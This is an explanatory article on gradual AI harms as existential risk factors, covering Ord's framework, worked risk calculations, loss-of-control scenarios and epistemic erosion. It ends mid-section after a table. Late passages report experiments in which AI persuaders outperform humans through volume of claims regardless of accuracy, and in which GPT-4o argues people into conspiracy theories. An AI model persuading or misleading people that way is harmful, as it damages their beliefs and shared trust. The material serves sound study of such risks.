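# Gradual AI harms as existential risk factors

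## Direct risks, risk factors and slow AI harms

An existential risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one itself. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its present form in 2020, with war between great powers as his main example. It has since entered debates about artificial intelligence because many of the harms that people attribute to AI are slow and partial, such as greater difficulty agreeing on facts, less effective institutions and the loss of skills that people stop practising. None of these would wipe out humanity, but they might leave a society less able to cope with a pandemic, a large cyberattack or an AI system that escapes human control. Some researchers therefore argue that the study of existential risk should include them.

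### What Ord means by a risk factor

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, as would a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. An existential catastrophe is any event or process that causes such a loss. The definition is deliberately strict and excludes a new dark age, however much suffering it caused, if humanity could eventually recover. Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper made existential risk an academic subject, used nearly the same test, requiring either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

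A direct risk is a hazard that could itself bring such a catastrophe about, such as an engineered pandemic. Great-power war, which Ord describes in *The Precipice Revisited* as war between any of "the world's most powerful countries or blocs", mostly adds to existential risk indirectly. Countries at war build more weapons and cooperate less, which makes every other danger harder to manage. To estimate the size of this effect, Ord asks how much existential risk would disappear if pressing a button could rule out such a war for the coming century. His answer, in a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*), was something like a tenth. He puts the total risk over the century at one in six, so a tenth of it is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points, far more than he attributes to asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural hazards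 combined.

Both figures are one philosopher's judgement. Someone who put the total at 1 per cent and agreed that the factor contributes a tenth of it would arrive at a tenth of a percentage point. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes from a reading group, lists Ord's claims about particular factors among those that the chapter supports poorly or not at all, though it allows that support might exist elsewhere. Even if the figures are unreliable, a factor's contribution can still be compared with that of an asteroid or a virus, because it is measured in the same unit. It is the difference between total risk as it stands and total risk with the factor removed.

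A security factor, the opposite of a risk factor, decreases the probability of an existential catastrophe, according to *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and he suspects that ordinary social goods such as education and prosperity are also security factors. The concept is useful for understanding slow AI harms because most of them weaken something that had been keeping risk low.

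The same thing can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his best guess for climate change as a direct risk was about one in a thousand over the century, mostly from mechanisms that nobody has yet thought of. He guessed that it contributed between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor, because warming uses up money, attention and international goodwill that countries could otherwise use to deal with pandemics or AI. He thought that even moderate warming might strain governments enough to raise the largest risks by a tenth. But he called these rough guesses, said he had trouble arriving at large contributions, and pointed to researchers in Cambridge who thought he was underrating the problem. The direct figure has probably fallen since. In his later review, Ord noted that emissions are following a lower path than many feared. He also noted that the UN's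 climate panel has narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme cases less likely. War is also both a direct risk and a risk factor. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of between 0.05 and 2 per cent for an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century.

### The medical model, and an objection

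Ord came to the question through global health. Researchers who measure the world's burden of disease sort illness by type, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much illness of every type would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is a risk factor, meaning that it raises the odds of several diseases but is not a disease itself. The term goes back to the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. William Kannel, a former director of the study, coined "risk factors" in 1961 in work on how high cholesterol and high blood pressure predicted later heart disease, according to the American Society for Preventive Cardiology's statement *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*.

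In medicine, as in the climate case, a risk factor can itself be a harm. *Behavior, nutrition and lifestyle in a comprehensive health and disease paradigm* lists both smoking, a habit, and diabetes, a disease, among the Framingham risk factors. The article also distinguishes a risk factor, which helps cause an illness, from a risk marker, which is only associated with it, so changing a marker may not change anyone's chance of falling ill. *Erectile Dysfunction Is a Hallmark of Cardiovascular Disease* uses a looser definition of a risk factor, which requires only an association with a higher probability of the outcome.

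In an online discussion, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, one participant doubted that existential risks (x-risks) and their risk factors differ in any useful way. If a factor Y makes a catastrophe X more probable, so that Pr(X|Y) > Pr(X), then X also makes Y more probable, Pr(Y|X) > Pr(Y), since both inequalities are equivalent to Pr(X,Y) > Pr(X)Pr(Y). The order of events doesn't separate them either, because a pandemic could kill much of humanity before a war, supposedly the risk factor, finished off civilisation. Another participant replied that the problem is with causation generally, since the equation "force equals mass times acceleration" doesn't show that a push caused a sofa to move either. People call something a factor relative to the problem they are working on, so war is an outside factor for someone who works on biological weapons, and bioterrorism is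 one for someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

The reply seems right. A diagnosis of lung cancer makes it more likely that the patient smoked, but curing the cancer would not change whether they had. Ord's button is a causal test, since it involves removing a condition and seeing what changes. The test is demanding when applied to AI. To show that AI reduced trust in public institutions, one needs grounds for thinking that trust would have been higher without it, not just evidence that trust fell as AI spread.

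Ord himself called the idea dangerous because so many good things might count as security factors. People who set out to work on neglected threats could drift into doing good in general or, as his interviewer Arden Koehler put it, reason their way back to whatever they had wanted to do anyway. In the book, Ord guessed that only a few risk factors are important.

### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on present-day AI

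Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, connected the work of two groups of researchers who rarely cited each other. Those who wrote about AI and extinction mostly assumed a future system at least as capable as a human across the board, called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Those who studied the present harms of AI seldom mentioned extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that some already documented effects of AI make catastrophe from familiar sources, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely, and that these effects could grow much worse within a decade even without AGI. Their definition of a risk factor, taken from Ord, also covers anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe.

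They trace two trends, one of which concerns power. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may race each other, skimp on safety and stop cooperating on other dangers. Large technology companies can push back against states that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms pay for news, for example, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. AI surveillance gives governments a new way to control their citizens. If it helped a repressive regime become permanent and global, that would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

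The other trend concerns information security, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use to cover both the health of public information and the defence of computer networks. Search engines and social media rely on AI systems that their owners tune for revenue, and these systems tend to favour material that makes people angry or afraid. As a result, polarisation and misinformation reinforce each other. Deepfakes, which are convincing synthetic recordings, make false stories believable and also let a guilty person dismiss a true recording as fake. These problems could threaten survival in a pandemic. Quarantine, masks and vaccination work only if enough people go along with them, which depends on trust in the authorities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories about COVID-19 as a sign of what might happen in a deadlier outbreak.

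They drew the whole argument as a diagram, with arrows from present-day AI, through its effects on power and information, to the established sources of existential risk. The colour of an arrow marks the kind of link:

| Link | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Rivalry between states | Unaligned AGI; resources diverted from other risks |
| Great-power war | Rivalry between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
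| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Carbon emissions | Training of large models | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between state and citizen | Stable repressive regimes |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between state and company | Poorer political decisions |
| Changed collective behaviour | Social media | Poorer political decisions; biological and environmental risk |

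The paper does not include cyberattacks as a separate link because it treats AI's effect on cybersecurity as raising existential risk only by worsening relations between states.

Counting the arrows in the diagram gives a rough ranking. Tension between states bears on five of the six sources of risk and surveillance on one, so Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that relations between states deserve particular attention. They rightly call such deductions speculative at best. The arrows don't show how large each effect is, so the electricity used to train a model gets an arrow just as an arms race does. The count would also change if someone split one box into two. The paper shows that the links are plausible, but not that any of them is large.

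Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could do a great deal to reduce existential risk, but they deliberately leave out almost all of its benefits because they did not set out to estimate its net effect. Their argument therefore cannot settle whether AI as a whole is a risk factor or a security factor. Removing all AI, for example, would remove intrusion-detection software as well as deepfakes. This omission matters less when assessing a single harm, such as misinformation that recommendation algorithms spread, because one can ask what would happen if that harm disappeared and the rest of AI stayed. They wrote before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots play no part in their argument.

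### From slow harm to existential outcome

The particular arrows rest on a more general claim about shocks, which are sudden events that a society must contain, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack. Response capacity is the society's ability to detect, contain and recover from a shock, and erosion is the slow loss of that capacity. The claim is that AI causes erosion, that erosion weakens the response to a shock, and that the weakened response makes an existential outcome more likely. If any of these steps fails, the slow harms may still be bad, but they do not raise existential risk by this route.

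The evidence is different at each step. Researchers can use experiments and surveys to study whether AI causes erosion, but it is hard to separate AI's effects from everything else that changes a society over the same years. Past shocks offer some evidence on whether erosion weakens the response. Looking back on COVID-19, Ord observed that countries pulled together for a few months and then split along existing political lines. He had held the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in very high regard, and thought that neither lived up to it. One hypothesis he had heard was that their staff could have managed such a crisis a generation earlier, but that their skills had declined through decades without use. If that is right, these institutions eroded without any involvement from AI.

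The last step is the hardest to support, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Ord himself says COVID-19 was not an existential risk, and a society can respond badly to a shock, lose millions of people and still recover. The argument must concern shocks so severe that the quality of the response determines whether society recovers or suffers permanent loss. Two related theories describe how slow damage might lead to such a loss. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI harms weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. In gradual disempowerment, a theory from Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, humans lose influence over their economy, culture and states without a sudden takeover.

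This affects which harms AI developers choose to test for. Before releasing a new system, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test it for dangerous capabilities. Testers may ask it questions that only a trained virologist could answer, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well people do a hazardous task with and without its help. If the results cross a threshold the company set in advance, its policy usually calls for stronger safeguards. Each risk domain, meaning a category of harm such as biological weapons or manipulation, needs its own tests and specialists, and good tests take months to build. No developer can cover every harm that AI might do, so each needs some rule for choosing. OpenAI's published criteria include whether a harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. A plague that spreads from a laboratory easily meets that condition,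 but a gradual decline in people's ability to judge evidence is much less likely to, even if it would leave them less able to stop the plague.

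## How to calculate what a risk factor contributes

Ord's button removes a condition entirely, but most risk factors come in degrees. Tension between great powers rises and falls, for example, and no government could bring it to zero. In *The Precipice*, Ord therefore compares the present level of a factor with the lowest level that people could achieve. The factor's contribution is the amount by which total existential risk would fall if people brought the factor down to that lowest level:

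contribution = Pr(X | present level) − Pr(X | lowest achievable level)

Here X is an existential catastrophe within a stated period, such as a century. As with the button, Pr(X | present level) means the probability of X if someone set the factor to its present level, not the probability of X given that one observes the factor at that level.

Ranking a risk factor alongside a direct risk assumes that existential catastrophes are all about equally bad, even though some are more likely than others. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains this assumption. A permanent collapse of civilisation might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but the difference is small next to what humanity would lose in either case.

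A risk factor's contribution depends on how far policy could reduce it. If the best policies could only halve the chance that AI erodes response capacity, erosion contributes half of what it would if policy could prevent it altogether. The contribution of a direct risk also depends on what policy can achieve, since nobody could rule out every pandemic, so a fair ranking has to apply the same standard of achievability to both.

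The measure also works less well for conditions that are harmful at both extremes. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a stressor that raises existential risk, but growth can also speed up the development of dangerous technology. He accepts that a variable may raise risk over one part of its range and lower it over another, so that it is not simply a risk factor or a security factor. Trust in authorities may be an example, because people who trust nobody will not follow a quarantine, while people who trust their government without question will follow bad policies as readily as good ones.

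Knowing exactly how much a risk factor contributes is not enough to decide where to spend money. Ord measures the importance of a risk by how much it adds to the total, and treats the ease of reducing it separately. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, he recommends dividing resources in proportion to contribution. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay written for a contest in criticizing influential texts, objects that Ord gives no argument for this rule and that it is only a conjecture in its apparent source. The essay also points out that some risks look easier to reduce than others, since scientists understand pandemics far better than they understand how to control advanced AI. The objection applies strongly to erosion, because it is much less clear how to restore public trust than how to stockpile masks.

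### Layers of defence

To calculate a contribution, one needs a model of how catastrophes happen. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. An event causes extinction only if it gets past every layer, so its probability is a product:

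p = c × g × e

In this equation, c is the probability that the catastrophe occurs, g is the probability that it becomes global if it occurs, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of them by a given proportion cuts p by the same proportion, but equal absolute cuts can have different effects. If c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, then p is 0.01. Taking 0.1 off c halves the risk, but taking 0.1 off g cuts it by only a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global almost at once, and little that anyone did afterwards would change that. They recommend spending on detection, deflection and food supplies instead.

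Their equation covers one risk at a time, though they note that it extends easily to several. It also covers extinction but not permanent collapse. Adapted to the terms used here, it becomes:

total risk = sum over all shocks of P(shock) × P(response fails) × P(no recovery)

Each probability is conditional on the step before it. Adding the products overstates the total, because humanity can suffer only one final catastrophe, but the error is tiny when the risks are small.

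The sum leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't begin with a shock. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that permanent human disempowerment need not start with a disaster. A complete total would therefore need a separate term for disempowerment that happens without one.

A risk factor can act on any term in the sum. Great-power tension might make an engineered pandemic more likely, which raises P(shock), or weaken international cooperation once one has started, which raises P(response fails). Erosion mainly raises P(response fails). The multiplier is the probability of failure with erosion divided by the probability without it, so a multiplier of 1.5 turns a 10 per cent chance of failure into 15 per cent.

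### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. They describe a single decade without erosion.

| Shock | Chance of shock | Response fails | No recovery | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Cyberattack | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Loss of control over AI | 2% | 25% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | | 0.23% |

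Ten such decades would carry a risk of about 2.3 per cent, well below Ord's one in six for a century.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of erosion and the multiplier is 1.5 for every shock. If erosion occurs, each product grows by half and the total rises from 0.23 to 0.345 per cent, an increase of 0.115 percentage points. Multiplying this increase by the 30 per cent chance of erosion gives an average increase of 0.0345 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the original total. That is more than the pandemic and the cyberattack together, which come to 0.03 per cent in the table.

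The size of the total drops out of the comparison. Write R for the total without erosion, q for the chance of erosion and m for the multiplier. The average risk is then (1 − q)R + qmR, which equals R + q(m − 1)R. The added part is q(m − 1) as a share of R, so erosion outranks a risk domain when

P(erosion) × (multiplier − 1) > that domain's share of total risk

In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Loss of control accounts for 87 per cent of the total, the pandemic for 8.7 per cent and the cyberattack for 4.3 per cent, so erosion comes second. The order would be the same if every one of these risks were ten times smaller.

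The rule slightly favours erosion because it uses each domain's risk before erosion increases it. Ord's measure starts from the world as it stands, where erosion may occur and total risk is 0.2645 per cent. Ruling out pandemics would then remove 0.023 percentage points, including the extra pandemic risk that erosion creates. Pandemics and cyberattacks together would account for 0.0345 points, exactly as much as erosion. Erosion still contributes more than either of them alone, but under Ord's measure the left side of the rule falls from 15 to 13 per cent.

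The result depends far more on the assumption that erosion weakens the response to every shock equally. If erosion left the response to loss of control unchanged, it would add only 15 per cent of 0.03 per cent, or 0.0045 percentage points, and would rank last. Loss of control makes up most of the total, so a factor that doesn't affect it can't add much, however badly it damages the response to everything else.

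There is some reason to expect erosion's multiplier to differ between risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate catastrophes that build up through many small steps, such as epidemics, from those that reach a global scale through a few points of leverage, such as a nuclear command system. A catastrophe that builds up gives people many chances to intervene, but it spreads more easily if they don't recognise the danger, can't communicate or don't trust each other. Those weaknesses are close to what erosion means, so its multiplier for pandemics might be large. In one scenario, an AI system rapidly improves itself and then kills humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this as a leveraged risk, but allow that it might instead be a fast build-up. A society would have few chances to respond to the leveraged version, and public trust might make little difference. If AI systems escaped control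 over months, and governments had to agree on shutting down services that millions of people used, trust and competent institutions would matter a great deal.

The multiplier also has a ceiling, because the response cannot fail more than 100 per cent of the time. In the example, the ceiling is 4 for loss of control and 10 for the other shocks. If someone believed that the response to loss of control would fail 90 per cent of the time even in a healthy society, its multiplier could not exceed 1.11, and erosion would add at most 4 per cent of total risk, down from 15. People who are very pessimistic about controlling AI therefore have less reason to worry about erosion of the response, though they may still worry that erosion makes the shock itself more likely.

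Erosion might also do more damage than the example assumes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish preventing an AI catastrophe from recovering after one, and warn that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. If erosion also multiplied the chance of no recovery by 1.5, the risk in an eroded decade would be 2.25 times as high as without erosion, instead of 1.5 times. Erosion's average contribution would rise from 0.0345 to about 0.086 points.

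### Why contributions do not add up to 100 per cent

By Ord's measure, the contributions in the example are 0.23 points for loss of control, 0.0345 for erosion, 0.023 for the pandemic and 0.0115 for the cyberattack. They add up to 0.299 points, or 113 per cent of the total risk. The sum exceeds 100 per cent because the measure counts some risk more than once. If a pandemic ends in collapse only because erosion had weakened the response, removing either the pandemic or the erosion would have prevented it, so the collapse counts in full towards both.

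Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an accident with this structure, the deadliest in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted extra planes to the one where they collided, and the congestion meant that aircraft could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The collision would not have happened without the attack, or if the aircraft had used separate routes. Each condition therefore accounts for 100 per cent of the accident, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

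In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described a list of existential risks as "just kind of one way of cutting up the total amount of risk". If every catastrophe has one direct cause, the direct risks can be shown as slices of a pie chart. Risk factors can contribute to several of these risks, so adding them as further slices would count the same catastrophes again.

The contributions of two factors can also overlap. Suppose distrust and lost skills are both certain to occur and each multiplies the risk by 1.5, so together they multiply it by 2.25. Removing either one would cut the risk by a third, but removing both would cut it by only 56 per cent. A report that attributed a third of the risk to each factor would therefore be wrong to imply that fixing both would remove two thirds of it.

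### Similar measures in medicine and nuclear engineering

Epidemiologists have a formula for the question that Ord took from them, how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. The answer, called the population attributable fraction, depends on the proportion of people exposed, P, and on the relative risk, RR, which is how many times as likely exposed people are to fall ill:

attributable fraction = P(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + P(RR − 1)]

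If a fifth of a population smoked and smokers were 15 times as likely to develop lung cancer, the attributable fraction would be 74 per cent. For the erosion example, P is 0.3 and RR is 1.5, which gives 13 per cent, the same as the stricter version of the rule. Attributable fractions can also add up to more than 100 per cent. Asbestos and smoking together cause some lung cancers that neither would have caused alone, and those cases count towards both fractions because preventing either exposure would prevent them. The relative risk for smoking comes from comparing many thousands of smokers and non-smokers. The evidence for erosion is much weaker because nobody can compare many civilisations with and without it.

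Engineers who assess nuclear power stations face something closer to this problem, since reactor cores rarely melt. They model the combinations of failures that could cause a meltdown, estimate the probability of each failure, and then calculate how much each component matters. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if the component never failed. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component had failed, divided by the present risk. A reliable emergency pump may have a low risk reduction worth, because making it perfect would change little, and a very high risk achievement worth, because losing it would greatly increase the risk.

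The same two measures, applied to the invented example, give different orders:

| Event or condition | Risk removed if it could not occur (percentage points) | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 0.23 | 7.7 | 44 |
| Erosion | 0.0345 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Pandemic | 0.023 | 1.10 | 5.3 |
| Cyberattack | 0.0115 | 1.05 | 1.8 |

Erosion ranks second by risk reduction worth and last by risk achievement worth. It is already fairly likely, so making it certain would not raise the risk by much, whereas making a pandemic certain would raise the total more than fivefold. Ord's measure is the difference that corresponds to risk reduction worth, so it is the better guide to which factors are worth removing. Someone deciding which warning signs to watch would also want risk achievement worth, by which erosion looks much less urgent than a new outbreak.

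### Where the numbers could come from

The chance of a shock is often the easiest input to estimate, at least for pandemics and cyberattacks, because smaller ones happen regularly. The multiplier is the hardest. Researchers could, for example, ask forecasters how likely an outbreak is to overwhelm health services if trust in health authorities falls below some level by 2030, and how likely it is if trust stays above that level. Dividing the first answer by the second gives a multiplier. Ord's measure requires the effect of trust alone, but a country where trust collapses will probably differ in other ways too, such as having a worse government. The ratio will include the effects of those differences unless forecasters set them aside.

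poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, offers a published example of this kind of reasoning for war. The author, who writes under a username, did most of the work at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, and spoke to about 20 experts. The method was to list specific routes from great-power conflict to catastrophe and assign a probability to each step. For nuclear winter, poppinfresh started from an existing estimate that a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia had about an 11 per cent chance of causing a severe one, then lowered it to perhaps 5 per cent because scientists dispute the underlying research.

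poppinfresh estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100, and a 35 per cent chance of a serious direct conflict in that time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a roughly 3 to 6 per cent chance that such a conflict would lead to an existential disaster.

The model omits the route most like erosion, in which tension weakens cooperation without causing a war. poppinfresh was too unsure of the dynamics to quantify this route, and was not certain that its net effect was harmful. Rivals may follow different policies, which protects the world if one policy is a mistake, and they may develop better defences against accidents as well as attacks. An estimate of erosion also has to allow for possible benefits. If losing trust in one central authority led people to build several independent sources of advice, the multiplier for some shocks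 could be below 1.

Expert elicitation collects judgements in a more structured way. Organisers typically question specialists separately, ask for ranges as well as best guesses, show them each other's reasons, and then ask again. *A critique of The Precipice* gives reasons to doubt that this helps much. It cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which experts often predicted political and economic events less accurately than simple rules did, and claims there is no evidence that forecasts more than about five years ahead are useful. People who forecast existential risks also get almost no feedback, so bad forecasters never find out that their forecasts are bad. The essay's four writers could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

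Their objection is strongest against estimates of the final outcome. Forecasters can get feedback on intermediate steps, such as how quickly a country detects an outbreak, and there are enough ordinary outbreaks to show who predicts these steps well. Breaking the problem into steps therefore helps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from an AI system's capabilities to harm in flowcharts, but doesn't assign them probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, because support for one does not carry over to the rest. Good data on outbreak detection, for instance, would not show whether a society that had lost a third of its people could rebuild.

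Crisis exercises could test the multiplier more directly. Organisers could randomly assign teams to manage a simulated outbreak either in normal conditions or with some of their capacity removed, such as reliable public data or the most experienced staff. Random assignment solves the problem of unlike countries, because the teams in the two groups differ only by chance. But detecting a plausible multiplier takes many exercises. If teams failed 25 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 37.5 per cent with reduced capacity, a study would need about 215 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference at the usual standard of significance. If failure rose from 10 to 15 per cent, it would need nearly 700 in each group. Organisers would therefore have to measure something finer than success or failure, such as the hours a team takes to identify the source of the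 outbreak. They would then need some reason to think that losing a few hours in an exercise means a higher chance of failure in a real catastrophe.

### How far errors move the ranking

Ord warns that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude, a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. In the book he says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Such errors grow when probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three inputs for a shock is typically out by a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically out by a factor of about seven. If all three are out by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is out by a factor of 27.

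In the example, loss of control stays first under almost any reasonable change. Erosion would need a multiplier of about 3.9 to match its figure in the first table, and the response to loss of control would then fail 97.5 per cent of the time. The ranking below first place is much less stable. Erosion ranks last with a multiplier of 1.1, passes the cyberattack at 1.2 and passes the pandemic at about 1.3. With a multiplier of 1.5, the pandemic moves back ahead if the chance of erosion is below about 18 per cent. Tripling the pandemic's risk also moves erosion into third place. So does cutting the risk from loss of control by two-thirds, because most of erosion's contribution comes through loss of control.

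These calculations change one input at a time, but the inputs may be linked. Rapid progress in AI could cause both erosion and loss of control, so the two would tend to occur in the same decade. If the chance of loss of control is still 2 per cent overall but 4 per cent in decades with erosion, the part of erosion's contribution that comes through loss of control doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their equation but acknowledge that they can raise or lower the risk. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might delay research on a treatment but also make it harder for a malicious group to act.

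It is more useful to ask whether the multiplier is closer to 1.1 or 1.5, and whether it applies to loss of control, than to vary it by a factor of three. Dividing 1.5 by three gives 0.5, which would mean that erosion improves the response. If the multiplier were 1.5 for the other two shocks, a multiplier of about 1.1 for loss of control would rank erosion above the cyberattack, and about 1.3 would rank it above the pandemic. Polls showing a drop in trust can't show which multiplier is right, because they measure how much a society has changed, not how much worse it would cope with a shock.

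## Damage to shared knowledge and public trust

To contain a shock, people need to know what is happening and believe roughly the same things about it. A response depends on this shared knowledge at four steps: someone has to notice the threat, enough people have to agree that it is real, they have to follow advice about it, and they have to coordinate, which often means making sacrifices in the expectation that others will too. Damage at one step weakens the later ones, since few people will follow advice about a threat they don't believe in.

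Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the term "epistemic erosion" for the way AI-generated content makes it harder to tell truth from fiction. They warn that long disinformation campaigns could destroy the agreement on basic facts that people need to make collective decisions. They list this among the catastrophes that humanity could generally recover from, so it would contribute to existential risk mainly by worsening the response to other threats.

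### How AI could weaken a response

Public health agencies look for outbreaks partly by scanning news and social media for reports of unusual illness. Synthetic text and images could make a threat harder to notice by adding false reports that someone has to check. For example, AI-generated reports of an explosion near the Pentagon drew thousands of shares in May 2023 before anyone debunked them (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*). The volume of synthetic material is growing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote part or all of about 9 per cent of US news articles. But an article that AI helped to write may be accurate, and software can sort incoming reports faster than analysts can, so the overall effect could be to make threats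 either easier or harder to notice.

Fakes also make it harder for people to agree that a threat is real, because they weaken genuine evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that hospitals in a distant city are overwhelmed, and then sees a video of crowded wards. If such a video is 20 times as likely to appear when the story is true as when it is false, the viewer should raise the probability to 69 per cent. If fakes are so common that the video is only twice as likely to appear when the story is true, the probability should rise to only 18 per cent. The video may be genuine and the viewer's reasoning correct in both cases, so a society could become harder to warn even if no fake ever fooled anyone. Trust in a newspaper or a hospital helps, because people who trust the source don't have to judge the video by itself.

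Personalised persuasion could make people less likely to follow advice. A leaflet against a vaccine gives everyone the same arguments, but a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for hesitating and keep answering for as long as they want to talk. A health agency can also use the same technology to argue for the vaccine.

Coordination could suffer if many people and governments rely on a few similar models. Nobody can master every subject, as Marchal and colleagues point out, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts, and increasingly on AI systems that summarise their work. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models. If ten national health agencies each had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a new virus and their errors were independent, the chance of all ten getting it wrong would be one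 in ten billion. If all ten followed the same model, the chance would be one in ten. The risk for real agencies would fall somewhere in between. Relying on the same source also has an advantage, because governments that start from the same facts may agree on a plan sooner.

### Hackenburg's persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people. They ran four preregistered experiments and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something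 unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed what the AI system would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised their effect by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

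The AI systems lost their lead only when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a debater. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. For both humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost unable to spot inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had only a 0.05 correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is the most worrying result for shared knowledge because it suggests that accuracy does little to help a persuader.

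The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

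The fading is stronger evidence against slow erosion than against a campaign during an emergency. Someone who wanted people to refuse a vaccine would need to change their minds only until the outbreak had spread. Slow erosion requires damage that lasts or is repeated, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Their participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, which most people outside a study would end. The experiments measured effects on policy opinions and a small donation, but not on trust in institutions. Hackenburg and colleagues name compliance with public health measures as something that still needs testing.

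### AI that corrects false beliefs

The same kind of conversation can make beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talk to an AI system that argued either for it or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Three of the four experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

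| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

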